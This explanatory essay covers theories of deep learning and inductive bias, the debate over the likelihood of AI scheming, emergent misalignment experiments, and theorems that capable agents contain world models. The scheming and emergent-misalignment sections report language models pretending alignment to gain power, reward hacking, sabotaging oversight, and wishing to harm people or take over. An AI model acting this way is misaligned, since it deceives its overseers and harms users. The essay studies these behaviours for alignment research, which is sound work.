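Defenders of the theory can reply that the local learning coefficient doesn't require a global optimum, since it describes the neighbourhood of whatever solution training found. This reply justifies the measurement, but it doesn't support the prediction about which neighbourhood training will reach. The evidence for that prediction is experimental. SGD moved between the expected polygons in the toy model, and the gridworld agent became more complex in steps as its regret fell. *Estimating the Local Learning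 Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best understood method for singular models. That explains why theorists start with it, but it isn't a reason to expect SGD to behave similarly.

### How much data the theory needs

Even if developers did use Bayesian learning, Watanabe's formula might not be accurate for real networks. The formula becomes exact as the amount of data grows without limit while the number of weights stays fixed, and real networks may have too many weights for their data to ever bring them close to that limit. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes this argument in detail.

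The coefficient is also very sensitive to small changes in the loss. Adding a millionth of w₁² + w₂² to the loss w₁²w₂² changes the coefficient at the centre from 1/2 to 1, because the arms of the cross are no longer quite flat. An estimate from a moderate amount of data would still be close to 1/2. That estimate might be more useful here than the exact value, but the theorem about unlimited data would no longer explain why.

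The essay gives two cases in which the formula seems to fail. In one, small networks learn modular addition (addition on a clock face). Another theory, based on the statistical behaviour of many neurons together, correctly predicts the free energy. The main term in that prediction comes from how each neuron's weights are distributed, rather than from a single low-loss basin around a singular point.

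The other case is approximating a large weight matrix by the product of two smaller ones. Each matrix has a list of singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. Singular learning theory gives a simple prediction if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks, most of the values decline gradually, roughly as i^(−α), where i is the position in the list and α is between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the thousandth value is still about 6% of the first. The list therefore has no clear gap between large and small values, and the predicted free energy is badly wrong.

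The essay's author still admires Timaeus's experiments and thinks they measure something real. On this view, the results belong to a broader thermodynamics of learning, in which quantities such as free energy and susceptibility are useful even if the loss has no exact singularity. A developer who only wanted a warning that a network was reorganising itself could accept this view and keep using the tools. But *You Are What You Eat* uses the formula itself to compare solutions, so its argument needs either evidence that the formula holds approximately at realistic sizes or a replacement that leads to the same conclusion.

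### A broad theory tested mostly on transformers

The mathematics doesn't require attention, layers or even a neural network. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) applies susceptibilities to Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematical logic, after adding noise to make their loss vary smoothly. If the approach works there, a change of neural architecture shouldn't be an obstacle in principle.

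Most experiments on language, however, have used transformers, and the detailed ones have used small transformers. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers with up to 6.9 billion weights and on a reward model with 9 billion, but point out that no one had compared the estimates from that work with a mechanism identified by other means. Their study tries to make that comparison in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights.

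They first replaced or removed internal signals in Pythia-1B to locate the components it uses to match brackets. They then measured the shape of the loss around each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in training. If the two methods detect the same thing, a component should become more tightly constrained when it starts to matter more for the task.

Changes in the total curvature around a component correlated moderately with changes in its effect on the predictions, with a median correlation of 0.51 after controlling for other factors. But much of this correlation came from a trend that all the components shared, and total curvature is not the learning coefficient. The number of constrained directions, a measure closer to the coefficient, followed changes in effect across all the components but didn't track the growth of a component already in the bracket circuit. Pythia-1B had also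 only partly learned the task, with about 60% accuracy on closing brackets.

So the geometry of the loss carries information about mechanisms in a model of this size, but much of that information may come from ordinary curvature. No one has run a test like the one for belief states, in which researchers derived a pattern in advance and then found it in four architectures. An obvious first step would be to measure training stages in a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text.

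### The distance from learning theory to values

In an online exchange, one critic argued that even if the theory did predict how large networks learn, a large and mysterious gap would remain between a theory of learning and a solution to alignment. The critic compared this approach to trying to understand a computer program by studying transistors. The same program can run on quite different hardware, and someone who knows everything about the transistors may know almost nothing about the program. The critic thought most research on inductive bias has this weakness.

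A researcher who hopes to use singular learning theory to understand human values replied that the comparison exaggerates the distance. The video game Tetris is about seven levels of abstraction above transistors, and reaching it took about 50 years from Alan Turing's early work on computation. The researcher argued that a theory of how structure, geometry and rewards give rise to goals would be only one level below a theory of values, so by the same crude arithmetic the remaining step might take seven years.

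The reply is right that some low-level theories are closer to values than others. Reward is already part of this theory's subject, while transistors have no similar connection to Tetris. But the reply's starting point is a theory that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can measure the learning coefficient of a gridworld policy and see that the policy heads for a corner or for cheese, but they have no general method for deriving the goal from the geometry. They would need to get from geometry to goals before getting from goals to values, and nobody knows how many further levels that first step involves.

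One participant in the exchange doubted that large networks can be described reliably at any level above directions in their internal activity and simple functions of those directions. The defender answered that people predict humans, companies and markets fairly well with descriptions that omit most details. Alignment may need only that kind of description, provided it is accurate about which unfamiliar situations are dangerous.

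### Modelling the training process directly

Researchers who consider the Bayesian starting point a mistake can instead build a theory from gradient descent. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is already emerging and call it learning mechanics. It would describe how gradients move a network through the space of possible weights, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects through space.

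Simon and colleagues are optimistic because researchers know the architecture, data, loss and update rule, and can record every weight at every step of training. These ingredients interact in complicated ways, but Simon and colleagues expect to make progress as physicists did, using exactly solvable simplified cases, limits such as infinitely wide networks, and simple laws for large-scale quantities. They aim to predict typical behaviour accurately and don't require worst-case guarantees.

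Deep linear networks are among the solvable cases. In the smallest version, the network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and should learn to multiply by a target s. If the weights start out small and equal, their product p changes during training according to

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

The product grows slowly at first because it is small, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches s. Suppose two such networks learn side by side, with targets of 4 and 1, and both products start at 0.001. The first reaches half its target at time 1.0 and the second at time 3.5. The total loss therefore falls in two steps, with the stronger pattern learned first.

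This calculation uses no probabilities over weights, yet it produces the kind of staircase that singular learning theory predicts, so stages in the loss are weak evidence for either theory over the other. A rising coefficient may not distinguish them either, since a network that learns one pattern after another also becomes more complex. A better test would use solutions with the same loss but different coefficients, as in the parentheses experiment, and vary the starting weights and step size. Singular learning theory would gain support if training still led to the solution with the lower coefficient, whereas a theory of the dynamics would explain more if the outcome depended mainly on the starting weights or step size.

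Learning mechanics already has practical uses. Scaling laws help developers decide how to divide computing power between larger models and more data, and related work lets them choose training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Simon and colleagues also hope to provide foundations for AI safety, partly by supporting mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. But they concentrate on aggregate quantities such as the overall loss, and two networks with the same loss can differ in ways that matter for alignment. Singular learning theory directly addresses how such networks differ, although it is less securely connected to real training.

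A change in how developers train networks would also affect the two theories differently. The equation for the two-weight network comes from gradient descent, so a new update rule would require a new equation. Watanabe's formula contains no update rule, so it could remain useful, but researchers would again have to show by experiment that the new method favours the solutions the formula predicts.

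## Inductive bias: why narrow training can produce broad misalignment

Singular learning theory tries to use the shape of the loss to derive which of many equally good solutions training will find. Other researchers measure this inductive bias more directly by checking which functions networks learn most often.

Alignment researchers made claims about inductive bias before anyone had measured it in systems like the ones they worried about. Some used it to argue that advanced AI might well deceive its developers, while others argued that such AI almost certainly wouldn't. In 2025, emergent misalignment provided a better test. This is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

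### Random weights favour simple functions

Part of the bias exists before any training. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each −1 or +1. It outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃ is positive, and no otherwise. There are four possible inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.0625.

Drawing the three weights at random from the same bell curve centred on zero makes some functions more likely than others. The six simplest functions, which ignore at least one input, each have a probability of 0.108. "Yes only if both inputs are +1" and seven similar functions each have a probability of 0.044. A single unit can't compute the last two functions, which depend on whether the inputs match.

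The bias is much steeper in larger networks. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, describe it with an approximate upper limit:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + c)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is the length in bits of the function's shortest description, and a and c are constants for a given network. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the limit on P(f). Nobody can calculate K(f) exactly, so researchers estimate it by compressing the function's list of outputs.

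This bias would matter little if gradient descent, which doesn't draw weights at random, overrode it. Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this by training small networks on yes-or-no functions with two variants of SGD. The networks learned each function about as often as one would get it by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, where SGD reached all the functions that were likely under random drawing.

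The match is only approximate, and the 2018 paper discusses possible cases where SGD diverges from it. The tasks were small, and because random weights almost never fit the data, the researchers had to use a mathematical approximation to estimate the odds of drawing each function. These experiments are good evidence that trained networks favour simple functions, but they give no estimate of how complex an honest or a deceptive policy would be.

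### Opposite forecasts about scheming

That missing estimate was the main problem in a dispute about scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned during training so that it can gain power later. A schemer earns high reward because it expects developers to change it if it doesn't. This makes its training record look like an aligned model's, so only the inductive bias can favour one over the other.

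In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) wrote that researchers don't understand these biases well, and analysed two possibilities. In one, the outcome depends heavily on what a network learns early. The network might first acquire a rough goal, such as collecting coins in the current training run. A small change could extend that goal to all future runs, giving the model a reason to perform well in order to keep its goal. Hubinger thought training would find this change more easily than a precise pointer to what the developers wanted.

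If chance events early in training don't affect the outcome, the simplicity of the final model matters more. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while an aligned model needs the particular goal its developers intended, so training should favour the schemer. One objection is that the schemer must also represent the training objective in detail to fake pursuing it, so its simple goal may not make the whole model much simpler.

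Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put more weight on a counting argument. In the strict version, many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. He preferred a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight. He put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems advanced enough to scheme.

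In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding two four-digit numbers. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Counting functions therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

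Some networks fit their training data perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks, some of which had weights close to those that SGD normally finds. Ordinary training avoids these solutions because it is more likely to produce some functions than others.

They also argue against the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with almost anything. On their view, "goal" is only a summary of behaviour, so researchers should ask which behaviours training favours. They think the known biases count against scheming, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. They put the probability of scheming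 arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* also gives a low figure, partly because deception requires several properties at once, starting with goal-directed behaviour.

The parody refutes any argument that counts all solutions equally. But one commenter on the essay replied that a sensible argument would weight the solutions, and that counting and simplicity arguments then amount to the same thing. A solution with a short description leaves more of the network free to vary, so more parameter settings produce it. Another commenter thought that most solutions would still be misaligned under any reasonable weighting, and a third asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image classifiers and helpful chatbots.

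A small calculation shows why they couldn't settle this by argument. Suppose one aligned policy and 1,000 scheming policies fit the training data equally well. If all are equally likely, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of scheming. If each schemer takes 10 more bits to describe, and each bit halves its probability, the odds are about even. If each takes 20 more bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against scheming.

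Nobody on either side had measured this difference. Carlsmith mentions the experiments on random weights as a possible reason to expect simplicity, but notes that he hadn't investigated them in depth. Belrose and Pope infer a bias against scheming from general facts about networks, without testing any policy that resembles scheming. Their forecast differs from Carlsmith's by a factor of about 250, partly because of the conditions he attaches to his. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post, returned to the dispute. Its definition of a counting argument includes the proviso "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. A measured bias could be such a reason, so the proviso leaves the main question open.

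Langosco and colleagues trained a network to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the network learned to go to the coin, though it could have learned some strange rule that fitted the altered episodes and failed elsewhere. The experiment showed that the bias favoured the wrong solution with the original data and the right one after a small change to the data.

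### Insecure code and its side effects

Emergent misalignment allows the same kind of measurement in language models. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The answers didn't mention the flaws, so no example stated a harmful intention. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Some of the models' replies were openly malicious, including wishes to harm people or take over.

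A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report misalignment rates of roughly 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The control was a matching set of 6,000 secure answers. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the comparison on a related model, the secure code produced almost no misalignment.

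According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Betley's team discovered the effect by accident, so neither simplicity bias nor any other theory had predicted it. Explanations came afterwards.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad answers in nine areas, including law, health and car maintenance. All nine sets produced broad misalignment, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Among models large enough to answer coherently, the effect generally grew with pre-training compute. Further training on 200 examples of secure code was enough to suppress it.

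In these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples on purpose. A developer is more likely to produce them by accident through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking during reinforcement learning can also lead to emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had tried something similar with real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. The results may differ because the models or the training differed, and it is still unclear how often broad misalignment will occur when no one is trying to cause it.

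Most of these models give harmful answers to ordinary questions, where a tester can easily see them, so they aren't schemers. The deception in the reward-hacking experiment is closer to what Carlsmith feared. Emergent misalignment is better evidence for the general claim that training can settle on a broad, unwanted solution when a narrow one would fit the data just as well.

### Why the general solution may be easier to learn

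A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. The broader rule is shorter because it needs no condition about the subject. Researchers can test whether it is also easier for a network to learn.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the tests cleaner by replacing insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises their results. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and even a single rank-1 adapter, a small trainable addition to weights that otherwise stay fixed, could produce it. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, full fine-tuning can adjust 25 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter has 10,000. If such a small change is enough, most of what the model needs for broad misalignment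 must already be in the model before fine-tuning.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues then compared the general solution with the narrow one, which they obtained by adding a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to the original model's on other subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the general solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is roughly how much a weight change of a given size lowers the loss. Stability is roughly how well the solution survives disturbances to the weights, which is close to what the local learning coefficient measures. Nobody had compared schemers and aligned models in this way.

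Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the general solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data as well as another but behaved better on unrelated questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they asked more questions. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were about equally misaligned. In most cases, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the more misaligned it became.

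### Personas from human text

The rival explanation starts from pre-training. Human text contains heroes, con artists and sarcastic forum users, and a model that predicts it well has to learn how such people write. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training selects and refines one of these characters, or personas, to be "the Assistant". On this view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Marks et al. say they do not know how much of a model's behaviour this explains.

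The reasoning works like a good predictor updating its beliefs. Suppose the initial probability that the Assistant is malicious is 1%. A malicious character would write insecure code half the time, and a well-meaning character would do so 1% of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Malicious characters in human writing also do other bad things, so the higher probability of malice affects more than code.

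If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the probability of malice should stay at 1%. This fits a result from inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers keep the bad answers in the training data but change the prompts to request them. When Drake and Eberstadt tried it, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for personas inside GPT-4o, and listed the features that became more active after training on bad advice. One of them, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, a reasoning model sometimes mentioned a "bad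 boy" persona in its chain of thought. Because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that training was activating something already present.

Good characters seem to matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features weaken during the bad training, and that reactivating several of them can make the model behave well again.

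In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where such features come from in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from an open pre-training collection for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the idea that the features represent characters, but testing whether the effect depends on such stories would require a model pre-trained without them.

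### Experiments that separate the two explanations

The explanations overlap, because pre-training on human text may be why the general solution is easy to learn. Inoculation prompting doesn't distinguish between them. Drake and Eberstadt say it works because the persona had been a shortcut to lower loss, and the new prompts made that shortcut useless.

Changing the training method is more informative because the examples, and therefore the evidence about the Assistant's character, stay the same. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on insecure code with adapters of different sizes. The rate of misaligned answers was 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, it was about 0.3%. A theory based only on what the examples imply about a character can't explain this decline.

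Their explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses the existing persona, which happens to produce some insecure code. With more capacity, the model can learn the narrow skill directly. This limits the claim that the general solution is easier, since whether it is easier can depend on how many weights training can change. It also depends on the data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave a rate of about 22%, and the smaller Qwen models showed no peak at low ranks when trained on insecure code.

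Other experiments by Drake and Eberstadt support the idea that the persona exists before fine-tuning. They took a direction associated with misalignment from one model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a model's own direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, so the direction accounted for only part of the misalignment. When they steered a model away from the direction throughout training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, perhaps because training produced the same behaviour in another way.

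Li and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment resembles a general change to an evil character. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 other prompts. They used these recordings to measure each prompt's distance from the centre of the training data, then compared that distance with how evil the fine-tuned model's answer was. The misalignment was broad but uneven. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the centre tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness.

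Li and colleagues also told the original models to act evil. This produced more evil answers on average than fine-tuning did, but the average correlation with distance was only −0.08. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil persona.

The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Li and colleagues used the layer with the strongest correlation and averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, and both choices tend to inflate a correlation. The results for models told to act evil ranged from −0.66 for one model to +0.69 for another. The persona account also doesn't require a character to behave the same way in every situation. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the account makes no prediction about how coherent the new persona will be.

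A stronger objection comes from comparing models trained on different data. In one model family, Li and colleagues found that the internal directions for misalignment from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77, where 1 means identical), while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. If training on both datasets had selected the same villain, removing that direction should have reduced misalignment in both models.

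The form of the examples also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. An account based on character would need to explain why the same bad advice implies less malice when it is written as code.

A third possibility is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the most popular answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, though the least popular answers caused more. Drake and Eberstadt found that training on secure code moved models back toward their state before safety training about as much as training on insecure code did, but didn't make them misaligned. Forgetting may therefore contribute to the effect, but it can't be the whole cause.

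Together, these experiments support a combination of the two main explanations. Pre-training provides features that represent bad behaviour, and fine-tuning uses them when they are an easy way to fit the data. The evidence fits poorly with the claim that every bad example selects the same evil character.

### From explanation to prediction

The combined explanation has begun to predict which training data will cause misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much a model's persona direction affected its loss on each of four datasets, and this correctly ranked the datasets by how much misalignment full fine-tuning on them would cause. A random ranking would have had a 1 in 24 chance of being correct. The distance measure used by Li and colleagues also requires only the original model, so a developer could use it before training to choose which prompts to test first.

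These modest predictions compare prompts or datasets within a few model families, and Li and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from written answers. Neither method has predicted a new kind of misalignment that researchers then found. Even so, researchers can check these predictions with a few days of computing, which they could never do with the forecasts about scheming.

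The basic effect is easy to reproduce. In October 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reported misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Each model answered 168 prompts eight times each, all from outside its training subject.

### Beyond transformer language models

Almost all the models in these studies are ordinary transformers, but one that Li and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B, belongs to a family that combines attention layers with recurrent ones. Emergent misalignment appeared in that model too, so it probably doesn't need attention in every layer. Li and colleagues also cite work on agents that process images as well as text. None of these studies tested a diffusion language model or a pure state-space model such as Mamba.

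There is little reason to expect broad misalignment to require attention. Neither explanation involves it, and Mamba learns many of the same features as a transformer from the same text. If narrow training did not produce broad misalignment in a model without attention, that would suggest that architecture affects which solutions are easy to learn, as the size of the adapter did.

The explanations depend more on training than on architecture. Simplicity bias doesn't require human text. The network that learned to go right instead of to the coin was trained without any, though its mistake was narrow and harmless. A theory probably needs something like the persona account, which assumes pre-training on human writing, to explain why training a model on flawed code also leads it to talk about harming people. If developers trained future systems mostly by reinforcement learning in simulated environments,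 the persona account could stop applying while simplicity bias remained.

Researchers could test this without waiting for such systems. They could pre-train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text without malicious characters, and then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues in which pre-training text about AI continued to influence a model's behaviour afterwards. If the model trained without malicious characters learned only to write insecure code, the persona account would gain strong support. If it became just as broadly misaligned as the other model, the cause would have to be something more general about how gradient descent fits data.

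## The theorem that capable agents contain world models

The explanations of emergent misalignment depend on how developers train a model. An agent-level theory can't use facts about training, so it has to reason from what a system can achieve. One quantitative result at this level concerns world models, which are internal representations that can be used to predict how actions will affect the environment.

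*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks must contain a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from sensing and reacting without any internal representation of the surroundings. Developers have since built capable agents without giving them an explicit model, but the theorem implies that any of these agents that meet its condition contain one anyway.

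### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. It has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of these transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

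A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A sub-goal might be reaching a state or taking a particular action there. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent is a policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It can be imperfect, up to a maximum failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about architecture or training and doesn't require coherent preferences.

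Under these conditions, the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with probability 0.3, and an outsider wants to learn this probability from the robot's behaviour. The outsider gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left, push the door ten times, and succeed if the door opens at most k times. Or it can turn right, push the door ten times, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The robot's first turn commits it to one of these options.

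If k is 2, the left bet wins with probability 0.38 and the right bet with probability 0.62, so a perfect agent turns right. If k is 3, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, and it turns left. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. The outsider can make this estimate from the robot's first move for each value of k, without watching it push the door.

Ten pushes give a coarse estimate, and a door that opened with probability 0.33 would also give 0.3. An imperfect agent makes the estimate coarser. If δ is 0.4, the robot may choose the worse bet as long as that bet wins at least 60% as often as the better one. It could then turn left when k is 2, because the worse bet's chance of winning is 0.38, about 62% of the better bet's 0.62. The estimate would then be 0.2.

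Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for getting the required result. The first turn adds one more, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21. Longer goals allow more pushes and a more precise estimate, as the formula shows for a few cases.

| Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
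| 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.0047 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

Long goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy at goals of depth 1,001 must contain a more accurate model than an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 11. The bound of 0.71 rules nothing out when the true probability is 0.5, because no estimate can then be wrong by more than 0.5.

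In the last column, however, even the better agent's figure for a one-in-a-hundred event at depth 11 could be wrong by almost five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited goals need not learn rare transitions, but rare accidents are among the events a safety engineer would most want an agent to predict.

### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1 the formula gives no limit, and Richens and colleagues prove that no better method exists for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to succeed, but it doesn't need to know how likely that is. It would choose a door that opens 90% of the time over one that opens 80%, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever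 the probabilities are, and the agent's choices carry no information about them.

This doesn't conflict with the evidence on belief states, because next-token training rewards accurate probabilities and one-step goals don't.

The one-step case also explains why an older result is weaker than it sounds. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, the regulator follows a deterministic policy. A regulator that does the same thing in every state would count as a model by that standard.

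### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random wandering, from 500 to 10,000 steps long, then queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600.

For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 at depth 10 and 0.155 at depth 600. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031 over the same range, with almost all of that drop coming by depth 100. Beyond that depth, the agent's own experience probably limited the estimate.

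Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still worked fairly well when the agents succeeded on average, which suggests that the worst-case assumption is stronger than necessary.

However, the experiment tested an easy case, because each agent built an explicit model of the environment from its experience and planned with it. The results show that the procedure can recover a model from the choices of an agent known to have one, but not how well it would work on an agent trained without an explicit model, which is the case that Brooks and his critics disagreed about.

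### Adapting to a changed environment

An earlier theorem covers agents that keep the same goal while the environment changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that adapts well to a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, one that includes which variables affect which others. As in the later procedure, an outsider recovers the model by finding where the agent's decision switches, but here the outsider does so while mixing different changes to the environment. When the agent's losses are small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to them.

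The 2024 theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as labelling an image. The 2025 theorem removes that restriction but establishes less about the agent's knowledge of causes. Suppose a state includes a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading. An agent that can achieve any goal in the room has to know how its actions change both, but it doesn't have to know that the temperature drives the reading. It would need to know this to adapt if someone broke the thermometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

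### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

Real agents often choose at random between actions and rarely see the whole state of their environment. Two papers from early 2026 extend the theorem to such agents.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an agent that randomises must still have a world model if its failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because tossing a coin to choose between the either-or bets always does at least half as well as the better bet, but reveals nothing about the odds. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and depth 1,001, the new error bound is about 0.032, compared with 0.024 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

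Cifuentes also simplifies the goals by asking only whether an agent would rather bet on one run of successes or one run of failures. The original bets cover every possible order of successes and failures, and the number of orders grows exponentially with the number of attempts. In the earlier example, a perfect agent would rather bet on the door staying shut three times in a row than on it opening once, but would rather bet on it opening once than on it staying shut four times in a row. These two choices alone place the probability of the door opening between 0.276 and 0.318.

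The extension to partly observed environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states. With no time limit, the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state, so its only decision is the opening bet. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might fail if the agent is penalized for taking too long, and that it does fail if the goals refer to observations instead of hidden states. For example, if a robot's goals concern only what its camera shows, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot models anything the camera can't see.

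*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a different approach to partial observation. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so an agent's success may not reveal the true transition probabilities, but it does reveal something about the agent's memory. Suppose the agent has to bet on one of two outcomes, and the first has probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet the same way each time. Averaged over the two, it wins half the time, while the best possible agent wins 80% of the time, so its failure rate relative to that agent is 0.375. An agent with a lower failure rate on these bets must therefore remember which history occurred. This conclusion is close to the idea that good predictors track belief states, but the argument starts from success at tasks instead of prediction.

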